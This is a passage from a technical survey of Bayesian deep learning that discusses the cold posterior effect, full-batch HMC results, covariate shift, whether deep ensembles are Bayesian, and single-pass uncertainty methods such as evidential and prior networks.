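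Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) avoids minibatch noise by computing every gradient over the whole dataset. It draws a random momentum $m$ and simulates the resulting motion of the weights $w$ in many small steps. Exact simulation would conserve the total energy $H = U(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|m\|^2$, so any change in $H$ is an error caused by the finite step size. HMC corrects for this error by accepting the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{-\Delta H})$ and otherwise repeating the old ones. If $H$ rises by 0.5, for instance, the probability of acceptance is 61%. This test also needs the whole dataset, so SGLD and SGHMC leave it out. HMC is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples, and in practice one can check for signs of failure but never prove convergence.

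### A sharper posterior predicted better

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used a refined version of SGHMC. It alternates between large steps, which cover ground quickly, and small steps, which are more accurate, and it saves a network at the end of each cycle. They also changed the temperature $T$ of the posterior:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto e^{-U(w)/T}$$

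This temperature acts on the distribution over weights, whereas the one in temperature scaling acts on the logits. At $T = 1$ the distribution is the true posterior. At $T = 0.1$ the prior and every training example count ten times. If one weight setting is three times as probable as another at $T = 1$, it is $3^{10}$, or 59,049, times as probable at $T = 0.1$. Someone who believed the model and the prior would have no reason to lower $T$ below 1.

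Yet Wenzel and colleagues found that lowering the temperature below $T = 1$ helped a lot, which they called the cold posterior effect. For a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10, predictions at $T = 1$ were worse than those of one network trained by SGD, and accuracy and NLL improved markedly below $T = 0.1$. Even at $T = 0.0001$, the averaged predictions beat the single network. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the best temperature was between about 0.01 and 0.2. The Brier score and ECE also improved.

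Wenzel and colleagues pointed out that many earlier papers had used cold posteriors with little comment, in one case because of a programming mistake. Variational methods often multiply the KL term by a number below 1, as Ashukha and colleagues did. Wenzel and colleagues showed that this approximates a posterior with a sharpened likelihood. They knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at $T = 1$.

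An inaccurate sampler is the most obvious possible explanation for the effect. The effect persisted at every batch size from 32 to 256, so minibatch noise alone did not explain it. Having too few samples did not explain it either, because extrapolating to infinitely many at $T = 1$ still gave worse predictions than a cold posterior. Wenzel and colleagues also compared their sampler with HMC on tiny networks of ten units per layer, using 100 data points generated so that $T = 1$ had to be best. The two samplers agreed closely, and both did best at $T = 1$. This rules out a gross error in the method, but agreement on such a small problem is weak evidence that the sampler also works on a network with hundreds of thousands of weights.

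### Augmentation, labels or the prior?

If the sampler was accurate, the problem must come from the likelihood or the prior. Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior, which gave each weight a Gaussian with variance 1. Each random network they drew from it assigned most CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, regardless of their content. But neither changing the variance nor scaling it to the size of each layer removed the cold posterior effect. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) later examined whether a prior that favours confident predictions could replace cooling.

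Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that the usual priors imply far too much label noise. People have labelled MNIST and CIFAR carefully, so relabelling an image would reveal almost nothing new. A cold posterior may express the belief that the labels have little noise better than the standard posterior.

Aitchison's *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) attributes the cold posterior effect to how people select images for such datasets. Suppose three people label each image independently and the dataset keeps only the images on which they agree. If each person chooses a class with probability 0.8, all three choose it with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$. The log-likelihood of the label is therefore three times what the standard model assumes, as it would be if the likelihood were cooled to $T = 1/3$. Wenzel and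 colleagues had considered a model that gives some probability to an extra outcome, but rejected it as non-Bayesian because that outcome can never happen. With selection, the extra outcome represents the images on which people disagreed, which exist but never enter the dataset.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) attribute the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, which Wenzel and colleagues (2020) had used on CIFAR-10. The altered copies of each image carry extra information, but the likelihood counts each original image only once, so the posterior is too wide. When Izmailov and colleagues reran the 2020 paper's code without augmentation, the effect disappeared.

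This is strong evidence for CIFAR-10, but augmentation cannot be the whole explanation, because Wenzel and colleagues used none on the film reviews. With the same kind of network, Izmailov and colleagues found that $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood on those reviews. They used HMC and a prior variance of 1/40 instead of 1, and either change could explain the difference.

### Sixty million passes through the data

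Izmailov and colleagues wanted the most accurate samples they could get, even if the method was impractical. They ran HMC on 512 of Google's machine-learning chips, using a 20-layer network and 40,960 of the CIFAR-10 training images. They left out data augmentation and replaced batch normalisation, which makes the prediction for one training image depend on the others in its batch.

They also derived how long each simulated motion should run. If the posterior were a Gaussian as wide as the prior, with standard deviation $\alpha$, the weights would swing like a pendulum, and after a time $\pi\alpha/2$ their position would depend only on the random momentum and not on where they started. With a prior variance of 1/5 and steps of 0.00001, one sample takes 70,248 steps, each using the full dataset. Three chains (independent runs from different starting points) produced 240 samples each after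 a warm-up. The total computation equaled more than 60 million ordinary passes through the data, enough to train about 300,000 networks for 200 passes each.

Izmailov and colleagues checked whether the chains had explored the same distribution by comparing the variance of all samples pooled together with the variance within each chain. A ratio near 1 means a single chain varies about as much as all of them combined. The ratio was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. For some individual weights it was very large, so the chains were in different parts of weight space. Some of this difference is harmless, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. Izmailov and colleagues say they found no evidence of poor mixing in the predictions, which slightly overstates the result, since the ratio was at least 1.1 for the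 other 9% of probabilities on CIFAR-10.

The table compares HMC with methods that need less computation. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and HMC choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images, so a lower value means a closer match. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two. The deep ensemble has 50 networks. The corrupted images have the same 16 types of distortion that Ovadia and colleagues used.

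| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| One network (SGD) | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field variational | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
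| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| SGHMC, cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |

On clean images, the true posterior predicted well. HMC beat the deep ensemble on accuracy and log-likelihood for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the film reviews, at $T = 1$. It was also slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images: a network trained on CIFAR-10 separated its own test images from house numbers with an AUC of 0.881, against 0.853 for the ensemble. (A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.991.)

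However, training without augmentation lowers the accuracy of every method. The single network that Wenzel and colleagues trained with augmentation classified 92.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, more than HMC did without it. The two networks differ in some details, and HMC used fewer training images, but anyone choosing a method for practical use would compare HMC with the augmented network.

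SGHMC with cyclical steps came closest to HMC's predictions, and mean-field variational inference was the furthest from them, apart from the single network. Izmailov and colleagues write that the deep ensemble had a lower total variation than SGLD and SGHMC on clean images, but their table shows a slightly higher value for the ensemble. The ensemble was still much closer to HMC than the variational network was, although people usually call only the variational network Bayesian.

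### Worse than one ordinary network

The ranking reversed on corrupted images. HMC's accuracy fell to 70.9%, about the same as a single network's and six percentage points below the deep ensemble's. At high levels of corruption, the single network did better than HMC. Mean-field inference, a much cruder approximation, beat HMC by more than four points. So approximate methods did well under dataset shift partly because they did not match the posterior.

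Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues explained why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, with a value of 0. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is multiplied by 0 for every training image, so it has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, that weight's posterior is the same as its prior, and its value in each posterior sample is a random draw from the prior.

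This does no harm unless the pixels change at test time. Suppose 100 of them become 1 and each weight has a prior variance of 1. Together they add random noise with variance 100 (standard deviation 10) to a hidden unit's input, which can easily exceed the contribution from the digit. In a network trained with weight decay, those 100 weights have shrunk almost to 0 because they don't affect the fit to the training data, so the unit hardly changes.

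Averaging the predictions of many samples does not generally cancel the noise in a network with ReLU units. If the noise is +10 in one sample and −10 in another, a ReLU unit outputs 10 and 0, which average to 5 rather than 0. In a linear model the noise does cancel, and the average prediction is the same as that of the single most probable setting of the weights.

Pixels that are always black are easy to remove, but the same argument applies to any linear relation between pixels that holds throughout the training data. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, only the sum of their weights affects the fit, so weights of 1 and −1 fit the training data exactly as well as 0 and 0. If noise then changes the pixels to 0.7 and 0.3, the weights 1 and −1 contribute 0.4, while 0 and 0 still contribute nothing. In convolutional layers, the argument applies to relations among the pixels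 in each small patch. Random noise breaks these relations, while shifting or rotating an image mostly preserves them. HMC did much better on shifted and rotated digits than on noisy ones.

Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to MNIST digits along chosen directions. HMC and a single network trained with weight decay were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary most. Noise along the 50 directions in which they vary least hardly affected the single network but made HMC's accuracy collapse. The effect can be very large on ordinary benchmarks too. HMC correctly classified 44% of the most strongly pixelated CIFAR-10 images, compared with 69% for a single network.

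A deep ensemble avoids this problem because it averages several networks that each have small weights in these directions. The weights are small mainly because of weight decay. Without it, the unused weights would stay at their random starting values.

HMC is not making a mistake here. The data really don't reveal what a bright corner pixel means, and the prior allows it to mean a lot. The trouble is that the prior is a poor description of photographs, in which noise in the corner rarely changes what the picture shows. Izmailov and colleagues therefore proposed a different prior for the first layer, with covariance

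$$\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The prior variance is then close to zero in any direction in which the inputs don't vary. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, the 100 bright pixels add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 10.

With this prior, HMC was competitive with deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 under shift, and improved most on noisy images. It remained worse than a single network on images with altered contrast. The new prior alone helped little for a convolutional network on MNIST. Neither priors with heavier tails nor a cold posterior fixed the problem. Izmailov and colleagues had to use small networks, because even those took HMC several hours on eight processors.

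### Cheaper sampling since 2021

HMC is still a research tool. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still treat the 2021 runs as the reference posterior and note that sampling is sensitive to its settings.

To sample the weights of a larger network, researchers usually start from a trained one. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, did this with SGLD and compared it with eight other methods. They trained networks to recognise sleep stages from 169 day-long recordings of mice, then tested them on recordings from other laboratories, from mice with a different genotype and from rats. Averaging predictions over different weights generally improved accuracy and calibration on these new recordings, but methods that combine several separately trained networks, including the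 ordinary deep ensemble, did best.

SGLD starting from one trained network mostly samples the region around it. The 2021 HMC chains produced varied predictions within a single run, but they took about 70,000 full-data steps between samples, and no sampler with a practical compute budget can move that far through parameter space between samples.

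## Why do ensembles do well, and are they Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called deep ensembles non-Bayesian and suggested why they might beat even exact Bayesian model averaging. Bayesian averaging assumes that one candidate model is right and averages them only because there is not yet enough data to identify it, so they describe it as "soft model selection". An ensemble combines its members into a more powerful model, which can help when none of them is right.

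Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two models available give heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, respectively. If both models start out equally probable and 20 tosses produce 12 heads, the first becomes $9^4$, or 6,561, times as probable as the second. The Bayesian average then gives heads a probability of about 0.9, while an equal average of the two models gives the correct 0.5. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did not test whether this is why ensembles of trained networks do well.

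### Different starts lead to different functions

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) investigated another explanation for why ensembles do well. They suspected that separately trained networks learn different functions, while the usual Bayesian approximations produce many versions of nearly the same function.

Fort and colleagues mainly measured disagreement, the fraction of test images on which two networks predict different classes. Inaccurate networks disagree more just because they make more random mistakes, so they divided the disagreement by the error rate. They also worked out an upper limit on disagreement by assuming that the networks make independent mistakes. Two ten-class networks that are each right on 90% of images would then disagree on 18.9% of them. Separately trained networks stayed below this limit, presumably because some images are hard for all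 of them.

Fort and colleagues then made variants of one trained network in four ways. They moved its weights in random directions, applied dropout, and drew weights from each of two Gaussians fitted to the last part of the training run. One Gaussian treated the weights as independent, and the other was low-rank, meaning it kept only a few main directions in which the weights had varied together. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the predictions of separately trained networks differed more than those of variants with similar accuracy. The gap was larger for harder problems and more powerful networks.

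They also gave house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how far five predictions from each method diverged, using the same sum of KL divergences that the 2017 paper had used for letters:

| Source of the five networks | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Different points in one training run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 |
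| Independent Gaussian | 0.034 |

The Gaussians with independent weights diverged less than a tenth as much as the separate networks. Fort and colleagues report no value for dropout in this test.

The distance between two networks' weights is a poor guide to how much their predictions differ. Some variants were far from the original network in weight space but made similar predictions. A straight line between two separately trained networks crosses a region of high loss, but a curved path can connect them while the loss stays low. Accuracy hardly changes along that path, but the predictions change a lot.

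These results are consistent with the poor results of dropout and variational inference in 2019, but the evidence about variational inference is indirect, because Fort and colleagues fitted their Gaussians to the path of ordinary training and did not train any networks with Bayes by Backprop or Flipout. They also tested a sampler designed to move between solutions by using a cyclical learning rate. Its networks were significantly less diverse than separately trained ones on both CIFAR datasets.

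### Exploring around one solution

The Laplace approximation and SWAG (short for SWA-Gaussian) both describe the region around a single trained network. The Laplace approximation treats the energy $U(w)$ near its minimum as a bowl. For a single weight, the width of the Gaussian follows from the curvature at the bottom:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{U''(w^*)}$$

A Gaussian centred on a minimum at 1, where the curvature is 4, has a standard deviation of 0.5. An equally good minimum at 5 would be eight standard deviations away, so the Gaussian would almost never produce a sample there, even though half of the posterior probability may be around it.

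For a network with a million weights, the curvature is a matrix with $10^{12}$ entries, so practical versions of the Laplace approximation simplify it. SWAG, which Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, avoids computing the curvature. It continues training with a modified learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around the solution, and fits a Gaussian to the weights it visits. The Gaussian's mean is the average of those weights, known as the SWA (stochastic weight averaging) solution. Its covariance combines a separate variance for each weight with a few directions in which many weights vary together.

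Maddox and colleagues report that SWAG performed well against MC dropout, a Laplace approximation, SGLD and temperature scaling. But SWAG, like the Laplace approximation, draws its samples from around one solution. Ashukha and colleagues found that even 50 Laplace samples on ImageNet performed only as well as a single network from a deep ensemble.

### The case for calling ensembles Bayesian

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argued that deep ensembles approximate the Bayesian average better than many methods that people call Bayesian. They reasoned that a computer can evaluate the integral that defines this average at only a few settings of the weights, so each setting should add something new. Suppose half of the posterior lies around a solution that gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and half around one that gives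 0.3. The correct average is 0.6. Averaging twenty samples from around the first solution gives about 0.9, while averaging one network from each solution gives 0.6. On this view, the networks do not have to be random samples from the posterior.

Wilson and Izmailov compared deep ensembles and mean-field variational inference with a reference built from many HMC chains, on a small regression problem with gaps in the data. An ensemble of 50 networks was uncertain in the gaps, much like the reference, while variational inference was far too confident there. Adding networks brought the ensemble's predictions closer to the reference, but drawing more variational samples made almost no difference.

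If their argument is right, also averaging over weights near each member's solution should improve an ensemble further. MultiSWAG fits a SWAG Gaussian to each of several independently trained networks and averages predictions over samples from all of them. Wilson and Izmailov compared it with deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, using the 16 types of distortion from the 2019 comparison. For the same number of training runs, MultiSWAG typically had a much lower NLL when the distortion was strong or the number of runs was small. With ten runs each, it also had a lower ECE on the more distorted images.

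MultiSWAG takes no longer to train than an ensemble, but its predictions need more computation. Wilson and Izmailov drew 20 networks from each Gaussian, so with ten training runs they averaged 200 networks instead of ten. They therefore also tested MultiSWA, which keeps only the centre of each Gaussian and needs the same computation as an ensemble at test time. MultiSWA also beat the ordinary ensemble, so part of the gain came from finding a better solution in each run rather than from sampling around it.

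In another experiment, Wilson and Izmailov varied the width of a network trained on CIFAR-100, in some cases after reshuffling 20% of the training labels. With ordinary training, the test error fell, rose and fell again as the network grew, a pattern called double descent. SWAG reduced the rise, and MultiSWAG removed it. They take this as a sign that averaging over several solutions protects a flexible model from overfitting. But they note that carefully tuned weight decay can also reduce double descent.

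### Testing the claim

The blog post *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2021) responds to a list of objections, including the argument from model combination. Ensemble members share one architecture and one training objective. If more data narrow the posterior to a single function, the members converge on that function too, and the ensemble stops averaging different hypotheses. This seems right for the coin example. If training could select either of the two models for each member, it would select the one that fits the 20 tosses better, so the ensemble would also predict 0.9. Members end up with different models only if training leaves some of them at a worse solution.

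Wilson and Izmailov have a weaker answer to another objection, that an ensemble weights its members equally instead of by posterior probability. They reply that separately trained networks have very similar losses, and that the posterior has a similar shape around each. But the posterior depends on the total loss over the training examples. With 50,000 examples, a difference of 0.001 in the average loss makes the likelihood of one solution $e^{50}$ times that of the other, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. A solution's weight also depends on the volume of the region around it, which is hard to measure, so nobody knows whether equal weights are close to the correct ones.

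Training also does nothing to make the spread of the members match the posterior. In the earlier one-weight dropout example, the loss has a single minimum. Every member trained with weight decay reaches it, so the ensemble shows no epistemic uncertainty, however few examples there are. Wilson and Izmailov accept that ensembles often make no sense when the posterior has one peak, but point out that neural networks have many. Even then, how much the members disagree depends on where training takes them.

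Wilson and Izmailov also argue that critics apply a double standard when they object that an ensemble would not reproduce the posterior even with infinitely many members. The same is true of the Laplace approximation and of variational inference with a Gaussian, however many samples one draws. Wilson and Izmailov would instead rank all these approximations by how closely their predictions match those of the exact posterior. By that standard, the HMC runs of 2021 support their view, since the ensemble's predictions matched HMC's better than those of mean-field inference did.

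In those runs, HMC was also much less accurate than the ensemble on corrupted images, which counts against a Bayesian explanation of the ensemble's success under dataset shift. Wilson and Izmailov acknowledge that a closer approximation to the posterior can be harmful in such cases.

### Attempts at a formal answer

The variational objective shows what ordinary ensemble training leaves out. In terms of the energy $U(w)$, one can write it as

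$$\mathcal{F}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[U(w)] + \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(w)]$$

Training each member with weight decay lowers only the first term, which is smallest when all the probability is at the lowest points of $U$. The other term is the negative entropy of $q$, which penalises narrow distributions. Without it, nothing sets the width of $q$. Gillis and Trappenberg credit a more rigorous link between deep ensembles and variational inference to Wild and colleagues (2023), who treat both as ways of minimising an objective over probability distributions. An ordinary ensemble corresponds to minimising that objective without the term that regularises the distribution.

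Repulsive ensembles try to put the missing term back. D'Angelo and Fortuin proposed them in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021). Each training step moves a member downhill on $U$ and also pushes it away from the other members:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\bigl[\nabla U(w_i) + \nabla \log \hat q(w_i)\bigr]$$

Here $\hat q$ is a smooth estimate of how densely the members are packed around $w_i$. The random noise in SGLD has an effect similar to the repulsion. The link to the exact posterior holds only with many members, since five networks give a very poor estimate of density in a space with millions of dimensions. Members can also move apart in weight space without becoming different functions, for instance by swapping hidden units. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also studied repulsion between the networks' outputs.

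Other corrections change what each member learns. Pearce and colleagues pull each member's weights towards its own random draw from the prior. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that this makes the ensemble approximate the posterior. However, a method of this kind had hardly helped in Osband and colleagues' exploration tests.

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, used the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which training behaves like fitting a linear model. An ordinary ensemble does not match the Bayesian posterior even at infinite width, so they added a fixed random function to each member, much like a randomised prior function. The modified ensemble is guaranteed to match the posterior only at infinite width.

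*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) looks for a prior under which an unmodified deep ensemble is an exact Bayesian average. Empirical Bayes chooses the prior that gives the training data the highest probability. Suppose three weight settings give the data probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05. An equal prior on all three gives the data an average probability of 0.15, while a prior with half its probability on each of the two best settings gives 0.2, the highest possible value. Because those two settings give the data the same probability, the posterior equals the prior, and the exact Bayesian average weights them equally, as a deep ensemble does.

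If all the members fit the data equally well, this removes the objection to equal weights. But a prior with all its probability on one of the best settings also gives the data a probability of 0.2, so the same argument would justify a single network as much as an ensemble, and it doesn't explain why averaging five networks works better than using one. Wilson and Izmailov also note that choosing a prior from the same data as the likelihood can lead to poorly calibrated predictions.

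### Is the disagreement responsible for the benefits?

Most of these accounts assume that ensembles do well under dataset shift because their members disagree on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption and found no evidence for it.

They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. (This $U$ is unrelated to the energy.) An ensemble's uncertainty equals the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between their predictions, summed over classes. If two members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 in a two-class problem, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The variance, summed over both classes, is 0.08. The ensemble's average prediction of 0.7 has an uncertainty of 0.42, which is the sum of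 0.34 and 0.08.

The variance was higher on shifted data, as earlier papers had found, but so was the members' own uncertainty. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain on average. They used ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five networks. In this comparison, the variance was almost the same for both kinds of image, with differences that were either a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant.

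This result does not follow from the formula alone. Two members that are certain of different classes have no uncertainty of their own, but their predictions have a variance of 0.5, and one might expect unfamiliar images to produce many such cases. Disagreement between members still adds to the ensemble's total uncertainty on shifted data. But it rises about as much as the members' individual uncertainty would predict, so it does not seem to be a separate signal of unfamiliarity.

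Abe and colleagues conclude that ensemble members are not true samples from the posterior, because exact Bayesian inference should give a higher variance on unfamiliar data even after this adjustment. Their evidence is a Gaussian process trained on inputs between 0 and 5 and used to predict between −5 and 0. This is a much larger shift than in most of their image tests, which used new photographs of the same classes, so part of the contrast between the Gaussian process and the ensembles may come from the kind of shift.

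Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network, WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the same classes. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network improved on one ResNet-18. The improvements had correlations of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some correlation is inevitable, because an image that the ResNet-18 got badly wrong leaves more room for both to improve. However, the correlation was about as high as one would expect between two ensembles, or two single networks, of the same quality. Averaging four networks and enlarging one seem to help on much the same images.

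In the broadest test, Abe and colleagues used 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks from earlier studies. Among single networks, accuracy on the original test set largely predicts accuracy on a shifted one, so a method adds robustness only if it does better on shifted data than this trend predicts. They found that ensembles followed the same trend as single networks for accuracy, NLL and Brier score. So did ensembles of different architectures, MC dropout and two methods that imitate an ensemble within one network. Calibration also followed the trend, except when measured by ECE, which showed little relation between the original and shifted data even for single networks. The finding therefore does not directly address the ensemble's lead in ECE in 2019.

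Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the width of a single network brought no gain on moderately or heavily distorted CIFAR-10 images. This seems to contradict the claim that a larger network can replace an ensemble, but the two tests made different comparisons. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble with a single network that matched it on clean images, while Ovadia and colleagues did not check whether their wider network matched ten networks on clean images. If it fell well short of the ensemble there, the trend Abe and colleagues found would predict that it also falls short on distorted images.

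The 2019 control shows that a modest increase in size is not enough for a single network to match an ensemble, but the 2022 results suggest that a single network can do so under shift if it performs equally well on unshifted data. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, because training a single network large enough to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

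## Can a single forward pass give the same uncertainty?

An ensemble of five networks has to run every input through all five, which may be too slow for a car and take too much memory for a phone. Since 2018 researchers have therefore looked for ways to get similar uncertainty estimates from a single forward pass, meaning one run of one network.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) proved in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that the entropy of an ordinary softmax is not a reliable substitute for an ensemble's disagreement. Suppose an ensemble has the same total entropy on two images, but its members disagree more about the first. The members' entropies must be lower on average for the first image, so at least one member is more confident about it, even though the ensemble has learned less about it. For example, suppose two members predict 99/1 and 1/99 for one image, and both predict 50/50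 for another. The total entropy is the same for both images, but each member is far more confident about the first.

Some methods keep several members but let them share weights. BatchEnsemble gives each member two short lists of numbers per layer and multiplies every weight in a shared matrix by one number from each list. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights and only 2,000 extra numbers per member. Each member still needs its own forward pass. MIMO (multi-input multi-output) trains one network to classify several images at once. At test time, the network receives copies of the same image and averages its outputs in one pass. Gillis and Trappenberg find the strongest uncertainty estimates only among methods that give each member a full network, and they count BatchEnsemble but not MIMO among these.

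### Evidence for each class

Evidential deep learning predicts a distribution over the class probabilities instead of the probabilities alone. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax with a layer that outputs a non-negative number $e_k$ for each of the $K$ classes, which they call evidence. The evidence sets the parameters $\alpha_k$ of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to one:

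$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

Here $\hat p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $u$ is the uncertainty, which falls as the total evidence grows. Three cases with three classes show how it behaves:

| Evidence | Class probabilities | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 0, 0) | 0.83, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.25 |
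| (0, 0, 0) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 |
| (30, 30, 30) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.03 |

The last two rows have the same probabilities, so a softmax output would be identical for both. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) calls a case like the last row "balanced and certain", meaning that the network predicts with high confidence that the outcome is random.

For an example with label $y$, coded as for the Brier score, the loss is

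$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k-\hat p_k)^2+\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}\right]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\bigr]$$

The sum contains the squared error and the variance of the Dirichlet. The KL term penalises evidence for wrong classes, because $\tilde\alpha$ is $\alpha$ without the evidence for the correct class. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data.

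Sensoy and colleagues trained one evidential network on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. They trained another on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on the other five. On these unfamiliar inputs, the evidential networks had much higher predictive entropy than MC dropout, a deep ensemble or several variational methods. On the five familiar CIFAR-10 classes, the evidential network's accuracy was 83%, compared with 84% for dropout and 79% for the ensemble.

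However, they compared the methods' entropy only on unfamiliar inputs, where a network that was unsure about everything would also do well. The added 1 in each $\alpha_k$ lowers confidence on all inputs. For example, with ten classes, 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the others give that class a probability of only 0.82.

### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

A prior network also outputs a Dirichlet distribution, but its training includes OOD inputs. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) wanted this distribution to be sharp around one class for a clear image, sharp around equal probabilities for an ambiguous one, and flat for an unfamiliar one.

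They noticed that a softmax network already implies a Dirichlet if one sets $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is the logit. Ordinary training leaves the sharpness of this Dirichlet undetermined. Adding 3 to every logit multiplies every $\alpha_k$ by about 20, which makes the distribution much sharper, but the class probabilities and the loss don't change. Malinin and Gales therefore trained the network towards two targets:

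$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[\mathrm{Dir}(\hat\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\bigr]$$

The target $\hat\alpha$ is a sharp Dirichlet around the correct class, and the user chooses how sharp. The table shows the AUC for separating CIFAR-10 test images from three other sets of images. The uncertainty score is predictive entropy for the ordinary network and MC dropout, and the spread of the Dirichlet (its differential entropy) for the prior network.

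| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network | MC dropout | Prior network |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.985 |
| LSUN | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.946 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.887 | 0.892 | 0.946 |

The spread also distinguished noisy inputs from unfamiliar ones. When Malinin and Gales added strong noise to handwritten digits, an ordinary network's entropy separated the digits from unfamiliar characters with an AUC of only 0.584, down from 0.988 without noise. The prior network's spread still separated them with an AUC of 0.998.

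The comparison favours the prior network, because neither competing method trained on any OOD inputs. It also leaves out deep ensembles. The method assumes that the OOD inputs in training resemble those it will meet later. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that nobody knows the true distribution of unfamiliar inputs, and suggest using another dataset or generating points at the edge of the familiar data. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) point out in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* that if one had the actual test inputs in advance, one could simply train a classifier to recognise them.

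### Does the evidence count examples?

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argued that the evidential loss does not train a network to estimate its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Working out which evidence minimises Sensoy and colleagues' loss for a single input shows the problem.

If an input always has the same label, more evidence for that class always lowers the loss and the KL term doesn't penalize it, so the best value of $u$ is zero whether the network was trained on one example or a million. If the input instead has two equally likely labels, the loss without the KL term is lowest with unlimited evidence for both classes, so $u$ is again zero. With $\lambda = 1$, the best evidence is only about 0.12 for each class, which gives $u \approx 0.89$.

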